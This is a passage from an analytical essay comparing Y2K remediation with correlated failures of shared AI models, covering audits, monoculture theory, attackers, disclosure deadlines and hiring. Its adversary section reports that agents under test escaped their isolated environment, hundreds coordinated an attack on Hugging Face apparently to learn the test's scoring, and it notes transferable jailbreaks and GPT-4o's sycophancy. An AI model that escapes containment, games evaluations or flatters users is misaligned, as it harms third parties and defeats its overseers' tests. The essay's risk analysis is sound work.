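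The only warning came from some of the expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model. They said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Colleagues had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether a few experienced testers' unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

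The Pentagon's engineers had also tested the parts of a change separately and then had trouble with the combination. But they never tested the whole patch, whereas OpenAI tested the combined model, including on real users. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because flattery did not count as a failure in any of them and probably counted as a success in the trial with users. The statistical limit has the same weakness, because ten thousand clean tests can set a limit only on the kinds of failure that the tester knows how to recognise.

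This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. Outsiders can't check what effect each signal had. OpenAI's admission that it released the model despite its testers' doubts is easier to believe, because it reflects badly on the company.

### How quickly can a provider undo a mistake?

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

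A provider that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for all its customers at once. Nobody could have reversed a bad Y2K repair everywhere that quickly. Visa's card readers were still a problem a year after its first deadline, because banks and shops had to update or replace them. Testing before release is therefore somewhat less critical for shared-model failures than it was for Y2K, as long as the failure does little permanent harm in the first few days.

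However, restoring an old version can't take back bad advice that people have already followed. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem, which can be harder with sycophancy because many of the people affected may have enjoyed it. And the provider can't withdraw a copy of a model that a customer has downloaded and runs independently.

Rolling back to an old version is even less useful against errors that separately built models share, because the old version helps only if it lacks the fault. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because the previous version was less sycophantic. If a medical misconception is common in the text that all the developers collected, their earlier models probably learned it too. Rolling back also doesn't reverse payments that copies of an agent have already made.

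After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. The sycophancy tests should catch the same fault next time, but volunteers and attentive testers are more useful for finding faults that no one has identified yet.

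### What can organisations check now?

An organisation that uses one model to check another can measure how often both get the same question wrong. The studies of correlated errors described earlier did this with public tests, but an organisation can use questions from its own work if it knows the right answers. Suppose the main model gets 100 out of 10,000 questions wrong, and the checking model gets 60 of those 100 wrong. The checker catches at most 40% of the main model's mistakes, even if it is right 99% of the time overall.

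Such an audit becomes less precise as the models improve, because there are fewer mistakes to examine. With 100 mistakes, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With ten, the margin is about 30 points, too wide to be much use. The organisation can find more mistakes by asking harder questions, but then the test no longer resembles ordinary use. It also has to repeat the audit whenever either provider changes its model.

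Developers may be able to reduce joint errors during training instead of only measuring them afterwards. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study mathematically how to train several accurate yes-or-no models on one set of data while keeping the probability that they all make the same mistake low. For example, several banks might use separate models, all trained on the same records, to approve loans. A good applicant whom one bank wrongly rejects can go to another, so the worst outcome is that every bank's model wrongly rejects her.

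Their answer depends on why the mistakes occur. One possibility is that the records happen to include nobody like the applicant. If people like her make up a proportion *g* of the population, a random sample of *N* records misses them all with probability

(1 − *g*)ᴺ

If a group makes up one in 1,000 records, a sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of its members. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records. Training ten models instead of one on the same sample changes neither figure. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, no training method can reliably avoid the shared mistake without more data.

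The other possibility is that the mistake comes from chance in the training process. Training often starts from random values, set by a number called a seed, and a different seed may produce a model that judges the applicant correctly. In that case, training several models on the same records with fresh seeds can help. The proof covers methods whose answer about a given person depends mainly on the seed and hardly at all on which records were in the sample. Let *q*, which must be below one half, be the probability that a single model gets her case wrong. Let *s* be an upper limit on how often the same seed gives different answers about her when the developer trains on two different samples. For at least a proportion 1 − √*s* of samples, the probability that all *k* models get her case wrong is at most

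(2*q* + √*s*)ᵏ

With *q* at 5% and *s* at 1%, the expression in brackets is 0.2. For at least 90% of samples, the probability that three models all fail is then at most 0.8%. Three fully independent models would all fail only 0.0125% of the time, so the guarantee is much weaker than independence.

Methods that give such stable answers also need much more data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that training each model on its own separate sample is usually more efficient, unless a developer wants the stability for some other reason. The probability that all *k* models fail is then *q*ᵏ, the same as for independent models.

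Sharing a base model can undo much of this benefit. Suppose one in ten possible base models has a weakness that makes half of the products adapted from it get the applicant's case wrong, while products adapted from the others always get it right. A single product is wrong 5% of the time. If three banks choose their base models independently, all three are wrong 0.0125% of the time, as before. If they share one, all three are wrong 1.25% of the time (0.1 × 0.5³), a hundred times as often. Repeating only the later stage of training generally can't remove a weakness in the base model.

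These results are a long way from a practical method for large language models. Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments, and their theory doesn't yet cover systems that write text. More importantly, their main results assume that the training records contain the right answers. Using separate samples protects against gaps in any one sample, but a false belief that is common on the web will turn up in all of them, and the models trained on them can all learn it. The two-digit year spread in much the same way, because nearly every programmer thought it was acceptable.

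Since no single test is enough, a developer can combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a bank might claim that its two fraud-detection models will both miss the same fraud in no more than one transaction in 1,000. A joint audit would support this claim, but the bank would also need evidence that the test transactions resemble current ones and are labelled correctly, and that neither provider has changed its model since the audit. A reviewer can challenge each point separately.

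Y2K fixes didn't need most of this argument, because the four rules of PD2000-1 defined what a system had to do, and setting the clock forward could test much of it. An AI safety case has to justify the choice of tests as well as report the results. A safety case for the April update of GPT-4o might have listed sycophancy as a risk, which would have made the missing evidence obvious. But a safety case can only help with risks that somebody thought to list.

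A safety case can also rely on restrictions that are easier to check than a model's behaviour. These are especially useful when copies of a model act together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent and limits each one to $100 a day. Together they can still spend $100,000 on the same bad purchase. If the payment system also limits their combined spending to $5,000, an engineer can submit payments that exceed the limit and check that the system refuses them, much as Y2K teams tested a date repair. The limit is ordinary software, so the engineer doesn't have to predict what the agents will decide to buy. It controls only the total, so the company still needs other safeguards against harmful purchases that cost little.

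## What changes when someone is trying to cause the failure?

A combined spending limit works well when purchasing agents make honest mistakes. But someone who wants to get around the limit will look for a way to pay that the system doesn't count, and testing beforehand can't rule out that one exists.

Y2K teams rarely had to worry about an adversary, meaning anyone or anything that searches for weaknesses and adapts when somebody repairs them. Nobody was trying to cause the date bug, and the calendar didn't change in response to repairs, so repairs lasted and people could safely discuss the faults they found.

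### What Y2K teams gained

A payroll program that could handle the year 2000 in March 1998 could still handle it at the rollover, unless someone had since broken it. Each repair reduced the remaining work, so a company with 500 faulty programs that repaired 20 a week could expect to finish in 25 weeks. The company could not rely on that estimate if an opponent began looking for a new fault in each program as soon as it was repaired.

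Owners could also share what they found. The aluminium plant in Tasmania avoided damage in 1996 because its operators heard about the shutdown at a sister plant. Telling every plant would have done no harm, because a date fault occurs at the same moment whether or not anyone knows about it. When someone publishes a security flaw, owners learn what to repair, but attackers also learn where to look.

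### The attackers people expected at the rollover

Security specialists still expected some trouble. In October 1999, they met for an international workshop led by the CERT Coordination Center, which helps organisations respond to computer attacks. Their paper, *Cyber Infrastructure and Malicious Expectations during the Y2K Transition Period* (1999), predicted that malicious activity would increase, partly because the media were paying so much attention to the date. It also warned that defenders would struggle to tell an intrusion from a genuine Y2K fault. For example, a company might dismiss billing fraud as a date error.

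The paper also described a "significant opportunity for malicious activity" in the many systems that had been repaired. One risk was that repair work gave many programmers, including outside contractors, access to important code. A dishonest programmer could have left a hidden way into the system, and a clock-forward test would not have revealed it, because the program would still have handled dates correctly.

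CERT/CC expected mostly familiar kinds of attack and no disruption on a regional or national scale. At worst, it thought, several destructive new viruses might spread widely and intruders might get into some corporate and national security systems. Y2K therefore had some adversaries. They could add to the confusion, but they could not bring the date forward or make a repaired program fail without first breaking into it.

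### One hundred unrepaired systems

Suppose owners have repaired all but 100 of 10,000 systems. A failure in any of the 200 important systems costs $1 million, and a failure in any other system costs $1,000. If the 100 unrepaired systems are a random selection, they include two important ones on average.

A date fault hits all 100 systems, whatever their function, and costs about $2.1 million. An attacker with time to break into only ten would choose the two important ones and eight others, which would cost about $2 million. Ten date failures at random would cost about $210,000 on average. Choosing targets therefore lets an attacker do nearly as much damage as the date fault with a tenth of the failures, but it doesn't raise the total above $2.1 million.

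The attacker can do much more harm by looking for new flaws in the 9,900 repaired systems, which include 198 important ones. If 50 of those important systems run the same program, one new flaw in it could cost $50 million. A Y2K manager who reported that 99% of systems were ready gave the board a good idea of the remaining danger. With an attacker, the same figure is far less reassuring because it means only that 99% of systems are free of known flaws.

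Statistical tests of AI are also less useful against an adversary. When a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, developers can put an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate, but that limit applies only to ordinary requests, which an attacker has no reason to send. Once he finds a request that reliably makes the model fail, he can send it a million times.

### Attacks that carry over between models

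Some outsiders look for inputs that make an AI model break its safety rules or misjudge something like a fraudulent payment. If many products run on the same model, one such input may work on all of them and cause a shared-model failure. An attack that also works on separately built models exploits a shared error.

In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that attacks they had developed on freely available models also worked on commercial models from other companies, though far less often on Anthropic's Claude than on some of the others. Those models are now several generations old, so the experiment doesn't show how often attacks carry over between models today.

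Studies of ordinary mistakes give some reason to expect the problem to persist, because more capable models tend to make more similar errors. But an input designed to deceive a model may work for different reasons than a tempting wrong answer in a test, so the rate at which models share ordinary mistakes could differ a great deal from the rate at which the same attack deceives them.

The rate matters because an attacker can practise on a model that he has downloaded, where nobody is watching. Suppose he collects inputs that fool this model, and a proportion *t* of them would also fool a bank's model. If each input succeeds or fails independently, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

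1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 0.3% if *t* is 0.03%, and 89% if *t* is 20%. The bank can't estimate *t* from an audit of ordinary transactions, because *t* depends on inputs an attacker chooses to cause trouble. It would need to test its models with deliberate attacks, and repeat the tests as attackers find new attacks.

### Agents that act against instructions

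An AI agent can itself be the adversary. When a safeguard prevents an agent from completing a task, the agent may try another way. This persistence is part of what makes agents useful, but it also means that blocking one harmful route may lead a thousand copies of the agent to look for others.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI was running the models without their usual safeguards and intended them to stay inside an isolated software environment, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. It also cites Bloomberg's report that the breach took hours, whereas a person would probably have needed weeks.

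METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This is the clearest known case of joint action by copies. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so they did not need to be hostile to Hugging Face to harm it.

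The number of participants doesn't prove that the agents influenced one another. If each had a 58% chance of joining on its own, about 700 of 1,200 would have joined without any contact. The messages make influence more likely, though, and influence would make rare behaviour much more dangerous. Suppose each copy has only a 0.1% chance of starting an attack. A test of a single copy would almost certainly look clean, but among 1,200 copies the chance that at least one starts is

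1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If the others then follow, a fault that appears once in a thousand tests becomes the behaviour of the whole group.

These agents lacked their usual safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary products would do the same. But it shows that a developer can't assume a test will stay isolated, because the agents may look for a way out. Unlike the victim of an outside attack, OpenAI could stop running the agents once it knew what they were doing.

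### The flood of software flaws

The largest recent test of Y2K-style repair under attack involves ordinary software. In 2026, AI tools began finding security flaws much faster than people could fix them. An April Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, called the task of repairing them all "the AI equivalent of Y2K". Many security professionals quoted or consulted for the article thought the outcome could be similar to Y2K's if companies made an enormous effort.

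Semafor's *Anthropic's Mythos won't solve the cybersecurity crisis* (2026) also noted the resemblance to Y2K, but objected that security was already in a terrible state and that governments, which are best placed to improve it, exploit software flaws for spying. By contrast, governments had little to gain from leaving Y2K date faults in place.

Much of this concern came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and servers. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, the search took two days, cost about $20,000 in computing and turned up several dozen other problems. The model could also write code to exploit such flaws, so Anthropic did not release it to the public.

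Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Its *Project Glasswing* announcement named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

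Y2K tools needed no such restrictions. Anyone could use a program that searched for two-digit years, and each additional user reduced the overall risk. A tool that finds security flaws is also useful to attackers, so restricting it gives some defenders a head start but leaves everyone else without the tool. The head start is also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

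Finding flaws quickly turned out to be the easy part. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for flaws that its models found in open-source software, which is free to use and often maintained by volunteers:

| Stage by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
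| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have been patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had sent more than half of those reports without an outside firm's review, so some may be false alarms. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

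*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a more critical report by VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 more fixes. The ledger and the dashboard evidently count fixes differently, but on either count, far more flaws have been found than fixed. Neither count shows how many users have installed the patches.

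The total for all software is also very high. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) relays a report from The Register that VulnCheck's count of new entries in the public catalogue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026). The two counts differ on whether the total had passed 100,000 by then, but both are about double the previous year's.

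Part of the increase came from VulnCheck and the software platform GitHub, which had expanded their cataloguing and added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Still, a VulnCheck researcher quoted by KIberblick believes that AI searches account for most of the increase. VulnCheck traced only 442 entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.

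### Which flaws do attackers use?

The Y2K rollover triggered every unrepaired date fault in a running system, but attackers are known to have used only about 1.4% of published flaws, according to VulnCheck figures in KIberblick. Attackers don't appear to prefer flaws found by AI. In the first half of 2026, they exploited 14 of the 1,061 such flaws that VulnCheck could identify, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

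Defenders can therefore focus on the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, such as those in widely used web software. But they have to guess which ones those are, and attackers can change targets in response. The number of exploited flaws may also grow even if the percentage stays steady, since 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, about twice the same share of the 2025 total. So far, the number exploited within a month of publication has stayed at about 200 per half-year, but many of the flaws published in 2026 are still new, and attackers may yet use them.

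Estimates of how much time defenders have differ so widely that they can't be measuring the same thing. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security company Recorded Future put the average at 24 hours, down from 72, according to Carrier Management. The difference matters because a company can test a patch properly in 80 days but not in one.

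Repairs may be getting slower at the same time. HackerOne, which helps companies handle reports of flaws, told the Wall Street Journal that the average time to fix a flaw had risen in a year from 160 to 230 days. It thought most companies were getting better at patching critical flaws, but that the growing volume of reports was delaying fixes for the rest.

### How long should a flaw stay secret?

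Security researchers usually tell a program's maintainers about a flaw privately and publish it later. They traditionally wait up to 90 days, which gives maintainers time to write a patch but also pressures them to finish it. Keeping the flaw secret protects users only until attackers find it themselves.

Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day. They then have about a 3% chance of finding it within 30 days and a 9% chance within 90 days. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 1%, those figures become 26% and 60%. Waiting 90 days is then much riskier, because by the deadline attackers have probably known about the flaw for some time while most users haven't heard of it.

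Anthropic used this reasoning in November 2026 when it shortened its disclosure deadline for serious flaws to 30 days, starting with those it reports in January 2027. Under its earlier policy, it had assumed that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, it now believes that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, plans to reduce its deadline to 30 days in January 2028.

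A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to find a flaw in secret, but it can't make an overworked volunteer write patches faster. If the deadline passes without a patch, every attacker learns of the flaw when it is published. Anthropic says it will send a patch or a temporary workaround with its reports where possible, and will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

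Even a patch can help attackers, because they can compare the new version of a program with the old one to see what changed. Google has reported that attackers use AI for this, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Users who delay an update may then be in more danger than before the patch was released. Releasing a Y2K patch did not increase the danger to customers who were slow to install it.

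Anthropic can be partly open about flaws it can't yet describe. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic releases them, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. Outsiders can use the hash to check the company's record later, but it doesn't help them protect their own systems now. In Y2K, an owner who found a date fault could simply tell everyone.

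### Did the rush to repair cause outages?

In November 2026, several large systems failed within about a week, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems the next day.

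Some officials blamed the rush to fix flaws found by AI. In a Financial Times report relayed by Singh in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Senator Mark Warner said organisations were under intense pressure to fix flaws immediately and sometimes applied several updates at once. Applying several updates at once is risky. If each patch has a 0.5% chance of stopping a system, and the risks are independent, installing 20 patches has about a 9.5% chance of doing so. Engineers may also find it harder to tell which patch was responsible.

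The evidence that this caused the November outages is much weaker, except at the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after staff patched flaws that AI had helped find in the programming language PHP. The NSA said only that its network had gone down during routine maintenance.

Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. It also said AI agents had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug and Apple an internal update, but neither company connected its problem to security flaws. At the FAA, the main suspected cause was a router, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). Rushed patching therefore probably caused one of these outages and may have contributed to others, but nobody has shown that it caused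 them all.

Y2K repairs caused outages too, including the one that cut off the Pentagon's satellite intelligence. But a Y2K team that finished early could keep testing until the rollover at no extra risk. When attackers are looking for the same flaw, the system stays exposed for as long as testing continues. In its May update, Anthropic advised organisations to spend less time testing and installing patches. This is sensible if an attack is likely soon, but it means accepting more failures like the NSA's. The other measures Anthropic recommends, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, may be the better long-term answer because they protect a system even when a patch is late.

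### Failures that need no attacker

Many correlated AI failures would happen without anyone trying to cause them. A provider can have an outage, retire a model or release a faulty update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. No attacker was involved in the November outage at Microsoft, which also broke connections to AI services from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Protos. Separately built models can repeat the same outdated tax rule, and copies of a trading agent can all sell at once.

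In these cases, Y2K's advantages largely apply. A developer can publish the outdated tax rule without helping anyone exploit it, and other developers can check their own models for it. Nobody will respond to the correction by searching for a new misconception, although a later version of the model may contain one by accident.

Accidents can still attract attackers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and interrupting banks and hospitals. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency soon saw hackers using the outage for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other information), according to Reuters' *Global tech outage disrupts industries, highlights risks of interconnected world*. The specialists at Gatwick had expected something very similar in 1999. An organisation planning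 for an AI outage should therefore decide in advance how its staff will recognise genuine repair instructions, since some offers of help may come from criminals.

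## What else made Y2K solvable?

A fixed date, a known cause, testable repairs and the lack of an adversary made the date bug repairable. Thousands of organisations paid for the work because most of them would have suffered from their own failures, and because auditors, regulators and business partners pressed the ones that hesitated. It also helped that almost nobody made money from the bug. The work ended because the number of faulty systems was finite.

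### Repairs that stayed done

In January 1998, the cash machine maker NCR began selling Y2K software upgrades for about $500 to $1,000 per machine, according to the trade site ATM Marketplace. Machines built from 1998 on needed no repair. Once manufacturers stopped making faulty machines, the number in use could only fall as owners upgraded or scrapped them.

Federal agencies could count down in the same way. *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (Dorobek, 1999) reported that they had repaired 99% of their mission-critical systems. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, still warned people who thought they were done to pay attention to their latest software and hardware. Many attempted fixes also introduced new bugs, according to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

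New bugs did not make the task endless, as long as each repair introduced less than one new fault on average. Suppose *N* systems are faulty and each repair introduces *r* new faults. The total number of repairs is then

*N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + … = *N*/(1 − *r*)

With 100 faulty systems and one new fault for every ten repairs, the owner needs about 111 repairs instead of 100.

AI providers replace the whole model, often before customers have finished checking the old one. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and, according to its account of the sycophancy episode, released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year, or about one every ten weeks.

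Suppose a company uses one model in *N* products, can recheck *c* products a week, and has to recheck them all each time the model changes. If the model changes every *T* weeks, the share of time during which every product has passed its latest check is

1 − *N*/(*cT*)

A company with 60 products that checks 12 a week needs five weeks to check them all. If a new version comes out every ten weeks, all its products are up to date half the time. If it checks only six a week, it finishes just as the next version arrives and has to start again.

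The formula is too pessimistic for known faults, because a company can automate its tests for those and run them overnight. Looking for unknown faults takes longer, and an earlier clean result is weaker evidence once the model has changed. Some providers let business customers stay on an old version, which increases *T* until the provider retires that version.

A provider can correct a shared model for all its customers at once, so each correction takes less work than a Y2K repair, but the checking never ends. Shared-error failures need even more frequent checks, because a company has to re-audit two models' joint mistakes whenever either model changes. If each model changes every ten weeks, the company needs about ten audits a year.

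### Who made the owners act?

Most owners had a direct reason to repair their systems. The Senate Special Committee's 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, says that recovering from the failure of a critical system would take 3 to 15 days on average and cost between $20,000 and $3.5 million. Thomas reports that BP Exploration's oil platforms had one error that would have caused significant disruption. The company told its consultants that finding it had justified the whole Y2K programme.

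Senior managers were nevertheless slow to act, and auditors were among those who pressed them. By 1997, Thomas says, most audit firms had written to their clients, advising them to have all business-critical systems certified for 2000 because the auditors might otherwise be unable to approve the accounts. An auditor has to consider whether a company is a going concern, meaning that it can stay in business for the foreseeable future. A company about to lose the ability to bill its customers might not be. The letters led to a flurry of requests to suppliers for assurances.

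The professional guidance was milder than these letters suggest. In October 1997, the English accountancy institute said that directors, not auditors, were responsible for finding Y2K problems, according to Accountancy Age's *2000 isn't auditors' problem* (1997). The American auditing board likewise held managers responsible and required no extra work from auditors unless they saw signs of trouble, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Y2K and the Going Concern* (1998).

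The English institute warned directors that if they gave weak answers, the auditor might qualify their accounts, which means formally recording a doubt about them. That gave boards a strong reason to discuss Y2K, but a convincing answer did not prove that the systems worked. The UK Shareholders Association wanted auditors to investigate for themselves, but the guidance did not require that.

Visa's difficulty was that a faulty card terminal harmed people who did not own it, such as a customer whose card came from another bank. Visa's ban on issuing cards that expired after 1999 lasted five years, according to The Independent. The ban protected customers, but it also spared the banks with faulty terminals any complaints about them.

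Visa used fines to put the cost back on those banks. It planned to charge them between £600 and £100,000 a month, depending on their volume of business, until they fixed the fault. (Thomas's summary gives a maximum of £10,000, but the news report he quotes says £100,000.) Since most terminals already accepted the new cards, the fines mainly affected the slowest banks. It is unclear how much the fines sped up the remaining repairs.

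Bank regulators could go further than Visa. In 1997, two senators wrote twice to the six federal agencies that supervised financial institutions, and the Senate Special Committee says the replies raised serious questions about the industry's readiness. The Federal Reserve later ordered the banking group Putnam-Greene to submit a detailed plan within 30 days, in what Mondaq describes as the first orders of their kind.

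Regulators also agreed on Y2K deadlines with First Data, which processed card payments and other data for many banks and credit unions. A fault there could have affected many of them at once. In March 1999, the company agreed to finish testing the last of six payment systems by 30 June and put it into service by 11 July, according to *Financial Agencies, First Data Agree on Y2K Readiness Deadlines* (1999), a press release from the OCC, one of the regulators. An AI provider whose model many banks use is in much the same position as First Data was.

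Pressure from investors was weaker. US law required listed companies to disclose serious Y2K risks, but their March 1998 disclosures were disappointing, and the Senate Special Committee found that some companies left Y2K out because they did not consider it a material threat. Companies most often said they kept silent because they feared lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. The threat of a lawsuit could therefore make a company less willing to admit that its systems were faulty, even if it also led the company to repair them.

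### Who gained from the bug?

Many people made money from fixing Y2K. Retired programmers came back to work for high salaries, and Thomas found it "particularly irritating" that some of the best-paid staff had helped cause the problem. Suppliers and consultants often recommended replacing a system because they earned more from a replacement than from a repair.

This raised the cost of the work, but it also encouraged owners to fix the bug. Hardly anyone had a reason to keep it. Lawyers might have profited from the failures, since some forecasts put the cost of Y2K litigation at more than $1 trillion, but they couldn't stop owners from making repairs. By the 1990s, storage was so cheap that a company lost almost nothing by giving up two-digit years, apart from the cost of converting.

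Sharing an AI model still saves money. A company that gives up the best shared model to avoid correlated failures may have to pay more, or accept worse results, while its competitors go on using the model. Owners of systems with the Y2K fault had no such reason to keep it.

### Why can a better algorithm lead to worse hiring?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can leave firms worse off even if it never breaks down and is more accurate than what each used before.

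In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each applicant is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can observe that value. A firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from the only algorithm vendor. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two human evaluators make mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available, and applicants accept any offer.

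An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are three applicants, two suitable and one unsuitable. A human evaluator ranks the unsuitable applicant first 20% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 50% of the time. The algorithm never ranks that applicant first, but ranks them second and last 50% of the time each. Neither method favors one suitable applicant over the other.

If both firms use the algorithm, the first to hire always gets a suitable person. The other hires the second person on the same list, who is suitable half the time. Together they make 1.5 suitable hires on average, or 0.75 each.

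If both use human evaluators, the first firm gets a suitable person only 80% of the time. When it makes a mistake, it removes the unsuitable applicant, so the second firm can't go wrong. When it chooses well, one suitable and one unsuitable applicant remain, and the second firm's own ranking puts them in the right order 65% of the time. The second firm therefore succeeds with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.72

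Together the firms make 1.52 suitable hires, or 0.76 each, which is slightly more than with the algorithm. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring a suitable person for each combination of methods:

| | Rival uses a human evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a human evaluator** | 0.76 | 0.725 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 0.75 instead of 0.76. The total is highest, at 1.625, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human, but neither wants to be the one using a human.

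The general argument needs only a little notation. Let *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>H</sub> be the average value hired by whichever firm goes first, using the algorithm or a human. Let *U*<sub>AH</sub> be the average value hired by the second firm when the first used the algorithm and the second uses a human, and define *U*<sub>AA</sub> and *U*<sub>HH</sub> in the same way. Firms adopt the algorithm to their joint disadvantage when

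*U*<sub>H</sub> + *U*<sub>AH</sub> < *U*<sub>A</sub> + *U*<sub>AA</sub> < *U*<sub>H</sub> + *U*<sub>HH</sub>

The left-hand inequality means a firm prefers the algorithm even if its rival already uses it. The right-hand one means the two firms would do better in total if both used human evaluators. In the example, the three totals are 1.45, 1.50 and 1.52.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume two conditions to prove that this can happen. First, the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, which makes the left-hand total smaller than the right-hand one. Second, if the algorithm were only as accurate as a human, the second firm would prefer its own ranking to a copy of its rival's, so the middle total starts below the left-hand one. As the algorithm improves, the middle total rises continuously until it exceeds both of the others, so it must lie between them over some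 range of accuracy. If the algorithm is more accurate than that range, both firms gain by sharing it.

The conditions don't always hold. They hold in one common model of ranking errors. They also hold in a second model when there are three applicants and the errors follow either of two standard distributions. With 15 applicants, sharing a ranking can be better than using independent ones under one of those distributions. In a third model, sharing makes no difference. The losses can also be small. In one example, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552, a loss of about 0.2%.

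### How large can the loss be?

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) left open how bad the result could be in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) answers this for any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that when each firm makes the best choice for itself, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best possible combination of choices would achieve.

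The proof compares the people firms actually hire with those they would hire under the best combination. Rivals that hired earlier will already have taken some of the people in the best combination. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the firms together have hired at least that much value. Otherwise, more than half of the value was still available when each firm's turn came. The firms could then have obtained at least that much on average by switching, one at a time, to their choices in the best combination. Since no firm can gain by switching, they must already be doing at least as well.

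Kleinberg and colleagues call this answer "rather reassuring". It rules out a collapse, but losing half the value would still be very serious. The bound also holds only if no applicant has negative value to a firm and every source is at least as likely to rank two applicants correctly as to reverse them. If a source can violate the second assumption without limit, the loss can be unlimited too. A model that has learned a false generalization about a group of people may be wrong about them more often than right, so the guarantee is weakest for the kind of shared error that causes most concern.

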